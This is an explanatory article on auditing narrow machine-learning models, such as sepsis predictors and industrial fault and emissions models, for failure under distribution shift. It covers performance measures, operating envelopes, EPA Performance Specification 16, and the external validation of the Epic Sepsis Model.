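# Auditing narrow machine-learning systems for failure under changed conditions in medicine and industry

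## What narrow models, distribution shift and audits are

A narrow model is a machine-learning model built to produce one kind of output for one defined task, such as the probability that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, or a warning that a factory machine is about to fail. Developers fit the model to past records, and it then applies the patterns in those records to new cases. This works while the new cases resemble the old ones. But over the years hospitals admit different patients and replace their laboratory equipment, and factories start making new products, so the data a model receives in use come to differ from the data it was developed on. This difference is called distribution shift. A model usually keeps producing scores during a shift, and users can't tell from a score alone whether it is wrong.

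An audit is a documented examination of a model against stated requirements. The model's operator, an outside body or a regulator can carry it out. Much of the work is stating requirements that are specific enough to check. A hospital can check that a sepsis model catches 80% of sepsis cases on the general wards and raises no alert for 90% of the other patients, but it can't check a requirement that the model "performs well".

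### A sepsis model and a fault detector

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors find it hard to recognise early. A sepsis model uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the electronic record to give each patient a risk score, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. Some models come from companies that sell record systems, and others from universities and their spin-off companies. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that one originated in a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and lists the Cleveland Clinic among its users.

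In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The briefing slides for the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) classify software that detects sepsis from patient data and raises an alert as a medical device, because it gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells the Johns Hopkins tool, announced the first FDA clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor only in May 2026, and said that the agency had not historically overseen such tools. The company has an interest in saying so, since its competitors lack the clearance. If no regulator has reviewed a model, the hospital has to audit it. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Mayo Clinic audited a model that predicts which inpatients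 need palliative care. Four people, not including the model's developer, took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday.

The industrial example is a model that flags process faults, such as a bearing or roll beginning to fail in a cold-rolling mill. In such a mill, pairs of rolls squeeze steel strip to the thickness a customer wants while sensors record the state of the line. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) studies one using a simulator that draws on real measurements from a steel company. The plant's own engineers, an equipment supplier or a university partner may build the model. For example, Samsung engineers and two Korean universities built one that estimates a quality measurement for each silicon wafer from sensor readings (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Streaming Virtual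 Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*). The plant's staff operate the model, and a fault detector that only advises them usually needs no clearance like the FDA's. Safety inspectors oversee the plant as a whole, while the operator's engineers, or someone they hire, are left to audit the model.

Both examples are narrow models. A general model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks, as a large language model can. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data from a chosen task or domain. A hospital could fine-tune a language model on its clinical notes and then ask it about sepsis or almost anything else in the notes. Developers also fine-tune narrow models. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned sepsis models that they moved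 from one group of intensive-care patients to another. A narrow model can also contain a language model. At two German hospitals, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested sepsis models that use a small language model to pick out disorders from the clinical notes. These models are narrow because their only output is a risk of sepsis.

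### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for everything a model takes as input and Y for the outcome it is supposed to predict. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a paper on a software library for finding shifts in health data, define dataset shift as a change in P(X,Y) between training and use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

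P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome. In each kind of shift, one factor changes while the factor paired with it stays the same.

**A change in inputs**, or covariate shift, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). For example, a hospital may start serving an older population, while a patient with given readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. Inputs often differ greatly between hospitals. Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 vital signs and laboratory values across two American collections of intensive-care records and one Swiss one. For any two collections, between 18 and 29 of the 48 differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. The two American collections had the highest number of significant differences (29) but the fewest sizeable ones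 (seven, against 16 and 18 for the Swiss-American pairs). This is probably because a significance test on this many patients detects differences too small to matter, so an auditor should ask how big a shift is as well as whether it exists.

The same kind of shift happens at the rolling mill when it starts making a new product. A different steel needs different roll settings, so the sensor readings jump and a detector raises an alarm although nothing is broken. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible, because software that adapts automatically to each new product may also adapt to a failing bearing and raise no alarm.

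**A change in outcome frequency**, or prior shift, changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). Sick patients look the same as before, but there are more or fewer of them, as in a flu season. In a Mexican COVID-19 registry, Fernández-Narro and colleagues found some types of health institution where almost every patient tested positive and another where positives and negatives were balanced. In industry, an example is a line of ageing bearings that fail more often, but in much the same way as before. When the outcome is a measurement rather than a yes or no, its whole distribution can shift. In the Samsung data of Choi and colleagues, the wafer measurements shifted gradually towards larger values from month to month.

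**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X). It can happen when a new treatment alters the course of a disease or when the definition of the disease changes. Older criteria for sepsis (SIRS) use signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, while newer ones (SOFA) use signs of failing organs. When a hospital switches, a patient with the same readings may no longer count as a case. In a chip plant, after a technician replaces a worn part in an etching chamber, the same temperature, pressure and gas flow may cut a deeper groove. A model fitted before the repair will then be off by a constant amount.

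Real shifts seldom occur one at a time, and the terms for them are less settled than the formulas suggest. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the condition that P(Y|X) stays fixed under covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor can easily change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. This is realistic, but the strict definition is still useful in an audit because it separates cases where what the model learned about the disease or machine still holds from cases where it doesn't.

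### Faults in the data pipeline

A model's input data can change even when the world they describe has not. Faust and colleagues report that the people checking the Mayo Clinic's model noticed a gradual fall in blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for the test, and that code was missing from the training data. The resulting fall looked like covariate shift, but it disappeared once the team linked the new code to the old input.

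Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe the same problem between hospitals, which may file equivalent tests under different codes or report them in different units. The model then receives a different variable under a familiar name. Other cases fall in between. *From compute to care*, an account of a hospital early-warning system, reports that the hospital switched to a more sensitive troponin test while the developers were still trying out the system in the background. Because the change was in the test and not in the patients' hearts, the developers rescaled the input.

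These faults can lower a model's performance as much as real shift does. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of death in intensive care, found that its software filled in missing values one way in training and another way in use. The mismatch lowered AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.13. By comparison, the sepsis models of Tranchellini and colleagues scored roughly 0.06 to 0.13 lower at an unfamiliar site than models trained on all of that site's own data. The mismatch raised no error message, and the researchers found it only because they went through the intermediate files.

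### Measures of performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women.

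Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real cases, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor looking at an alert cares most about positive predictive value, because the doctor doesn't yet know whether the patient is a real case.

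AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman without one. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, although no woman could then reach the 10% threshold.

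Calibration covers what AUROC leaves out: whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The standard check fits a small regression to the outcomes,

logit P(Y=1) = a + b · logit(p)

where p is the model's predicted probability and logit(p) is ln(p/(1−p)). The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1. Its ideal is 0, and a positive value means that the model predicts risks that are too low on average. The calibration slope is the value of b when the regression is free to choose both. Its ideal is 1, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right, and an intercept of 0.81, which is not: there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. So a model can rank patients very well and still put the whole group too low on the scale.

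Prior shift causes problems that people don't expect. An example is a sepsis model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, run on 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these) | 90 | 98 |
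| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

Nearly half of the alerts used to be correct, but now only one in seven is, even though the model has not changed. Sensitivity is measured only among patients with the condition and specificity only among those without it, so a change in the mix of the two groups does not affect either measure, or AUROC. It does make the predicted probabilities inaccurate. If they were exactly right at 10% prevalence, then at 2% the true odds for any patient are 9/49 of the predicted odds, and someone with a score of 50% has a risk of about 16%. The calibration slope stays at 1, while the intercept drops from 0 to about −1.7.

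A fall of that size is not far-fetched. Bayesian Health puts the prevalence of sepsis at 2 to 4% in acute care generally and at 20 to 40% among patients whom a clinician already suspects of having it. (Those suspected patients also look sicker, so moving a model from one group to the other would change more than P(Y).)

AUROC can also stay steady while a model creates more work for staff. At one of the German hospitals that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and sepsis prevalence was 1.7% in both years. The share of patients who would have triggered an alert rose from 12% to 17%. A calculation weighing caught cases against false alarms showed no significant loss of usefulness, but the study used old records, so staff never had to respond to the extra alerts.

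### Internal, temporal and external validation

All of these numbers depend on whose data are used to calculate them. A model tested on the data used to develop it will look too good. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this by fitting models to predict death after injury, using samples of different sizes from one large trial. Ten of the 14 inputs were noise. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 when models were fitted to small samples and tested on those same samples.

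Internal validation corrects for this within the same population. In cross-validation, for example, developers split the data into groups, fit a model on all but one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every group. This gives a realistic estimate of how well the model will perform on new patients from the same population.

Temporal validation uses later data from the same or a similar setting. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model developed on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Such tests are useful, but *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, rates temporal validation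 as weak. The hospital's practices and record system are often much the same as before.

External validation, in the strict sense, tests an unchanged model on data from a site that did not supply its development data. Some writers, including Van Calster and colleagues, also count data from a later period at the same site as external. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, became known for doing badly on the strict form of this test. Passing once shows less than people tend to assume, because performance varies with place and time. Collins and colleagues therefore object to calling any model "validated" without saying where and when.

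### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar errors

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the development data. Whether it causes an error depends on what the model has learned correctly. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), which deals with 3D printing in manufacturing, explains that new inputs alone do not make a model less accurate if it has captured the true relation between inputs and outcome. Most models have only approximated that relation over the range they were fitted on. Outside that range, the approximation can fail even if the process itself has not changed.

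A shift can even make a model look better. Fernández-Narro and colleagues trained models to judge from dispatchers' notes whether an emergency call in the Valencia region involved an immediate threat to life. The models performed best on calls from 2020, whichever years they were trained on. The researchers attribute this to the COVID-19 lockdown, which reduced the variety of injuries and routine calls and made the remaining calls easier to classify. Lasko and colleagues warn that someone could cheat in the same way, by filling a test set with easy cases.

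A model can be wrong even on familiar inputs. When Tranchellini and colleagues trained sepsis models on all the available training data from a site and tested them at that same site, AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77. At an AUROC of 0.70, if we pair a patient who develops sepsis with one who doesn't, the model ranks the wrong patient as higher risk in three pairs out of ten. Part of the reason may be that two patients can have identical records up to a given hour, yet only one goes on to develop sepsis. The difference between them is not in the model's inputs, so no model can recover it from those inputs. An operating envelope, the stated range of inputs and conditions within which someone has validated a model's output, therefore needs an error rate for cases inside it as well as a boundary.

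## Stating the conditions in which a model has been shown to work

An auditor starts by listing the conditions the existing evidence covers. For a sepsis model, these include the inputs and their units, the record system and laboratory equipment that supplied them, and the patients. They also include ward procedures, such as how often nurses take vital signs, and what staff did with the score. Without this list, a hospital can't tell whether its own patients resemble those tested. An industrial auditor makes much the same list, with steel grades or engine loads in place of patients.

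### Intended use and operating envelope

A medical device's intended use is a statement of who may use it, on which patients and for what purpose. The FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health sepsis tool for use on adults from their arrival in the emergency department or admission to hospital until the end of their acute care. The FDA (2024) had authorised an earlier product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, for a narrower group of patients, those whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis and for whom they have ordered a blood culture.

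Engineers usually state the conditions as an operating envelope, with numbers for each input. The table compares the Bayesian Health tool with a model that predicts smokestack emissions under US rules.

| | Sepsis tool | Emissions model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 115 items from the patient's record | Normally three or more process readings, each with a minimum and maximum |
| Equipment | Any electronic record system | One installation, with its own sensors and fuel |
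| Cases | Adults in acute care | Operation within the declared ranges |
| Use | A flag that staff weigh with other findings | Showing that the plant meets an emission limit |

A tool's intended use can include patients in whom it has not been validated. According to the FDA summary, Bayesian Health has not validated its tool in maternity patients, in people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or in trauma patients whom doctors have not yet stabilised. The intended use as worded still includes an adult who left the operating theatre an hour ago. ImmunoScore's intended use covers patients admitted to hospital, but its maker has not validated it in intensive care. An auditor should record which patients the tool has been validated in, and ask what the hospital does with alerts for everyone else.

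The FDA also clears a product for sale to many hospitals, while the emissions rules require each operator to test the model after installing it. A hospital that buys a cleared sepsis tool therefore still lacks the kind of local test a power plant must run.

### The declared ranges in Performance Specification 16

Gas turbines and boilers emit nitrogen oxides, which harm health, and regulators limit these emissions. A plant can measure its emissions by drawing gas from the stack and analysing it, or predict them from process readings such as temperatures, pressures and speeds. Prediction costs less and needs less maintenance and space, according to *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions* (2023).

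The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (2023), first issued in 2009, sets out how an operator shows that such a model is good enough to demonstrate compliance. It covers physical equations as well as machine learning. An operator who uses regression has to make the training data available, and one who uses known physics has to state the assumptions.

Before the certification test, the operator lists every input with its minimum and maximum, and supports these ranges with development data, vendor information or engineering calculations. EPA calls the ranges the operating envelope. The operator also names conditions such as the type of fuel, and may use the model only under those conditions. Nobody can set the humidity for a test, so the operator has to work out its effect and extrapolate to the weather expected later. The evidence for humidity is therefore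 weaker than for inputs that an engineer can control.

If an input leaves its range after certification, the plant can't use the resulting predictions to show compliance, even if they happen to be accurate. The operator also needs a plan for detecting such cases. Where the operator has not defined and supported the ranges clearly, EPA limits the model to the values that occurred during the certification test. A hospital could adopt the same default if a developer can't tell it which values appeared in the training data. (A general model that takes free text has no such list of ranges to start from.)

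The operator must also check every sensor at least once a day. The operator can compare two sensors that measure the same thing, or use a small model to cross-check the inputs. EPA classes a sensor as defective if it reads outside the envelope, even when it is working properly, because nobody has validated the predictions made from such readings. If a sensor fails, the operator needs approval before replacing its reading with an estimate. Clinical models routinely fill in missing values, and the intensive-care software described earlier, which filled them in differently in training and in use, is a good reason to require approval there too.

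### The certification test and relative accuracy

For certification, a test team measures the stack gas with an approved reference method and compares each result with the model's average over the same minutes. The team tests at a low load of at most 50% of the maximum, a high load of at least 80%, and one in between. It needs at least three runs at each load if the plant uses the model only to report when emissions exceed a threshold, and at least nine at each load if the plant uses it to show continual compliance. A run normally takes at least 21 minutes of sampling, so the nine runs of the shorter test take a little over three hours and the 27 runs of the longer one take about nine and a half.

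The main result is the relative accuracy, for which lower is better:

RA = (|d̄| + |cc|) / R̄ × 100%, where cc = t · S / √n

Here d̄ is the mean difference between the reference measurements and the predictions, S is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of runs and R̄ is the mean reference measurement. The confidence coefficient cc allows for the small number of runs, and t comes from a table in the specification.

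If nine runs have a mean reference measurement of 50 parts per million (ppm), a mean difference of 2 ppm and a standard deviation of 3 ppm, then cc = 2.306 × 3/√9 = 2.306 ppm, where 2.306 is the value of t for nine runs. The relative accuracy is (2 + 2.306)/50, or about 8.6%.

Section 13.1 of the specification sets the limit according to the concentration. The relative accuracy may not exceed 10% above 100 ppm, or 20% between 10 and 100 ppm. Below 10 ppm, the mean difference may not exceed 2 ppm. The 20% limit applies to the example, which passes easily. These numbers are worth checking against the current text, because EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2023) acknowledged an error in section 13.1 and listed the limits the agency had intended. eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60*, the government's continually updated text of the regulation, had the same ppm limits in August 2026.

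The same mean difference of 2 ppm can produce quite different scores:

| Runs | Standard deviation | Divisor | Confidence coefficient | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 ppm | 50 ppm | 2.31 ppm | 8.6% |
| 3 | 3 ppm | 50 ppm | 7.45 ppm | 18.9% |
| 9 | 2 ppm | 50 ppm | 1.54 ppm | 7.1% |
| 9 | 3 ppm | 120 ppm | 2.31 ppm | 3.6% |

The three-run row matters because the specification is unclear about the shorter test. In one passage, all nine runs count towards the relative accuracy, while in another the operator calculates it at each load, from only three runs. The last row applies a rule for clean plants. When average emissions are less than half the emission standard, the operator divides by the standard instead of the measured mean. With a standard of 120 ppm, this lowers the score from 8.6% to 3.6% for the same errors. An auditor comparing two plants therefore needs to see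 the differences in ppm as well as the percentages.

Operators may also run extra tests and reject some. In the 27-run version, they can do 12 runs at a load and drop three. They must report the rejected data, so an auditor can recalculate the result with every run included.

### Bias, variance and correlation

A model that shows continual compliance has to undergo three statistical tests as well.

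The bias test uses the runs at middle load. If the mean difference is larger than the confidence coefficient, the operator must multiply later predictions by a correction factor. In the example, the mean difference of 2 ppm is less than the coefficient of 2.306 ppm, so no correction is necessary. If the standard deviation were 2 ppm, the coefficient would drop to 1.54 ppm and the model would need correcting, even though its relative accuracy would be better. The same offset is easier to detect when the results scatter less, so passing the bias test does not prove that a model has no bias.

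The variance test, an F-test, compares the spread of the predictions with that of the measurements at each load. With nine runs of each, one variance must be about 3.4 times the other for the difference to be significant, so only a large mismatch will fail the test.

For the correlation test, the operator pools the runs from all loads and needs a correlation of at least 0.8 between predictions and measurements. When emissions change a lot with load, a model can reach 0.8 by predicting the differences between loads well, even if it predicts the variation within each load badly. EPA waives the test where the process can't vary enough for the test to work.

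EPA explained its choice of limits in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009). Some commenters objected to the 10% limit because systems that measure emissions directly had to meet only 20%. EPA replied that the 20% limit reflected the equipment of the 1970s, and that most of the predictive models in its data could meet 10% repeatedly. It accepted looser limits at low concentrations, where error in the reference measurement accounts for much of the difference between that measurement and the model's prediction. These are reasonable grounds for an emissions rule, but they concern what models can achieve, and a hospital setting a limit for a sepsis model also has to consider how much error does harm.

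Other commenters wanted a longer evaluation, like the one for plants that trade emission allowances. EPA refused because a longer evaluation would make predictive models too expensive to use. The certification test is a compromise between evidence and cost, and its few hours of measurement can't cover every season or state of wear.

### Audits after certification and changes to the process

During the first year, the operator audits the model in each quarter that has no yearly test by comparing it with a portable gas analyser or the reference method. An audit needs only three half-hour measurements, while the yearly test needs at least nine runs. If the model passes every audit in the first year and the next yearly test, one mid-year audit can replace the quarterly ones until the model fails. Three commenters had asked EPA to drop the quarterly audits, one of them arguing that these models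 are inherently reliable. EPA answered that it knew of no data to support that claim.

These later audits cover less than the first test. EPA confirms in its answers to operators that the quarterly audit need not include three loads. For the yearly test, section 9.4 requires runs only at the normal operating level, although EPA describes it in the same answers as a three-load test for models that report excess emissions. A plant that follows section 9.4 may never check the model at low load again unless the model has to be recertified. An auditor should find out when each part of the declared range was last tested, not just when the model last passed.

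The operator must recertify the model after a failed audit or a change that could alter emissions significantly, such as an ageing turbine, a new operating mode or different emission controls. EPA gives the example of a plant that developed and tested its model at 80–100% of its operating range and later wants to run at 50–100%. The operator must repeat the relative accuracy test, and the statistical tests where they apply, to show that the model works over the wider range. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days after the change, whichever comes first. In the meantime, predictions made with any input outside its old range don't count.

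Hospitals make the same kind of change when they extend a sepsis model from patients with suspected sepsis to every adult on the wards. The software is unchanged, and the old results still hold for the original group, but they provide no direct evidence about the added patients.

### New combinations of ordinary readings

Every input can lie within its own range while the combination is new. Suppose a turbine's load and fuel flow each varied from 50 to 100% of their maximum in the development data, but fuel flow always stayed within five percentage points of load. Plotted against each other, the two ranges form a square, but the data lie in a diagonal band that covers only 19% of it. A load of 60% with a fuel flow of 95% passes both range checks, although nothing like it occurred in development. It might mean a fuel leak or a broken flow meter. A patient with a high fever and a slow pulse,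 perhaps because of heart medication, is a similar case.

As the number of inputs grows, a fixed number of test runs covers a smaller share of the possible combinations. Ten inputs that can each be "high" or "low" have 1,024 combinations, and a 27-run test can include at most 27 of them.

A joint envelope describes which combinations of conditions are allowed. An aircraft's flight envelope, for example, specifies combinations of altitude and airspeed instead of a separate range for each (*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, 2023). *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out that separate ranges work well when developers can simulate every combination densely enough, but that data from real industrial processes usually don't cover all the combinations the ranges allow.

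The simplest joint envelope is the convex hull, the shape a sheet would make if stretched tightly around the data. It would exclude the faulty fuel reading above. But Schweidtmann and colleagues note that it can't exclude a hole in the middle of the data or a gap between two clusters. They therefore check for holes and separate clusters first, and use the hull only if they find neither. If they find either, they train a classifier to draw a tighter boundary, which can have a complicated shape but depends on settings that are hard to choose automatically.

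Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured how much the choice of envelope shape matters. They declared one region off limits in data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The convex hull still contained 54.7% of the test points from that region. An envelope made by combining small zones of influence around each recorded point contained 4.2% of those points, and 0.55% after the researchers adjusted it using examples from the region.

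The tighter envelope also leaves out conditions in which the model may work well. The researchers set its threshold to exclude about 10% of new cases resembling the recorded ones. The collision-avoidance system has a vertical and a horizontal component, each with its own envelope. Of the test points that belonged to the permitted conditions, only 59% fell inside the envelope for the vertical component and 46% inside the one for the horizontal component, because the recorded data had never reached large parts of the permitted region. In a hospital, the equivalent would be many patients with no score.

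Convex hulls also have this problem when there are many inputs. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites an argument that with 100 or more inputs, a new case almost never falls inside the hull of the earlier ones. The Bayesian Health tool has 115 inputs, so a hull might exclude nearly every new patient, including those on whom the tool works well. Using a hull also requires a lot of computation when there are many data points.

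Separate ranges take much less work than a joint envelope. They fit on a page, staff can see at once which reading is out of range, and an auditor can check them without the development data, which a vendor may refuse to share. Where engineers know how two inputs should relate, they can often keep these advantages by adding a range for that relationship. In the turbine example, requiring fuel flow to stay within five points of load catches the bad combination without new software. For a model with dozens of loosely related inputs, nobody can list all such rules, so a joint envelope fitted to data becomes more worthwhile.

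A prediction can be wrong inside either kind of envelope. Christensen and colleagues warn that theirs shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) describe software that predicts nitrogen oxide emissions. It checks each input's range and also calculates how far the inputs, taken together, are from the training data. In one sample report, every input was in range and the distance was ordinary, but the prediction received a trust score of only 65 out of 100, partly because several versions of the model disagreed. Potts and colleagues had emissions measurements from only one turbine, so they could not check whether such scores matched the real errors on the other 56, for which they had only process readings.

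### Direct measurements and clinical outcomes

For any of those turbines, an engineer could check the model's predictions with a gas analyser at the stack. The analyser measures the same quantity that the model predicts, over the same minutes, and independently of the model. The engineer can also choose the conditions, for instance by holding the turbine at half load until there are enough runs. The measurement has its own error, but people can study that error separately.

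People diagnose sepsis by applying criteria to a patient's record, so a sepsis model can't be checked against an instrument reading, and two careful reviewers can disagree about the diagnosis. For this reason, the FDA requires makers of sepsis software to justify their reference diagnosis clinically and to describe how they decided which patients had sepsis.

A warning that a patient will develop sepsis within 24 hours can't be checked when it appears. During those hours, a doctor may see the alert and give antibiotics. If the patient then stays well, it's often impossible to tell from the record alone whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. Testers also can't make patients sicker to fill a gap in the test data, the way an engineer can change the load on a turbine.

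Some clinical models are more like the emissions case. For example, a pathologist can check the ovarian-tumour model ADNEX's prediction that a tumour is malignant by examining tissue, but only if the patient has a biopsy or surgery. For sepsis models, the auditor also needs to list which definition of the outcome the testers used, who applied it, and whether those people could see the model's alerts.

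## Testing a clinical model at a hospital that did not supply its training data

Before a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients, it fixes the model version and alert threshold, chooses which patients to include, defines sepsis, and decides which of each patient's scores will count. Then it runs the model on old records and measures discrimination, calibration and the number of alerts. If the results are good enough, it finishes with a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the scores.

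The dispute over the Epic Sepsis Model shows how much the early decisions can change the result. Epic Systems sells electronic record systems, and by 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports what it calls the first independent validation of the model, carried out at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

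### Fixing the model, the threshold and the patients

The original Epic model gives each input from the patient's record a fixed weight and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later test of the same model, reports that Michigan was not one of the three.

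Michigan used a threshold score of 6, which a hospital committee had chosen from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. An auditor should fix the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who has seen them can pick the threshold that makes the model look best. It also helps to agree at that point on the highest rate of false alarms the staff can handle.

The choice of patients matters just as much. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer version of the Epic model on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. AUROC was 0.89 across all visits, but 68% of them were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, most of whom are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency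 department, AUROC was 0.75. The Michigan audit covered hospital admissions, so 0.75 is the fairer comparison.

### What the Michigan audit found

The audit covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met the government's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure. They used only the model's scores from before the patient met the definition. Discrimination was poor, with an AUROC of 0.63, and so was calibration.

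The model raised at least one alert in 6,971 hospitalizations. There were 2,552 with sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of them. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, so its positive predictive value was 12%, and staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients (6,971/843 = 8.3) to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported this number as 15, but staff would need to evaluate about that many if they picked patients at random, since one hospitalization in 15 involved sepsis.

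The figure of eight comes from the most favourable way to count, because it assumes that staff evaluate each patient only once, at the first alert. If they evaluated patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would make 109 evaluations for each case.

A hospital also wants to know how many patients the model finds that its staff would otherwise be slow to treat. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases and one in every 38 patients flagged. Of the sepsis patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway.

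In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer cases than the 33% caught at 6, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

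Epic also said that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. That is a better argument, but it implies that a hospital shouldn't expect the advertised accuracy from the model as delivered. The company also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alert system might well save lives despite a low AUROC, perhaps by making staff think about sepsis more often, but we can't tell from this association whether the model or other changes at the hospital reduced deaths.

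### Billing codes and other definitions of sepsis

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the audit, attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted patients as cases if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and it set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing differs between hospitals and departments, and that a model developed this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, although they miss some cases.

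Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong given its definition of sepsis. Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it built the first model before Sepsis-3, the current international definition, existed. Sepsis-3 requires signs of infection and a rise in the SOFA score for organ failure. Older clinical criteria did exist when Epic built the model, though, and the Michigan audit used criteria of that type.

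Definitions of sepsis differ considerably in which patients they count. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied five of them to the same 286,759 hospital encounters. The share with sepsis was 4.4% under the government's surveillance definition, 7.2% under billing codes, 7.5% under Sepsis-3 and 11.3% under the oldest definition. The definitions also identified different patients. Sepsis-3 identified 21,550 cases and the surveillance definition 12,494, but only 7,763 cases met both.

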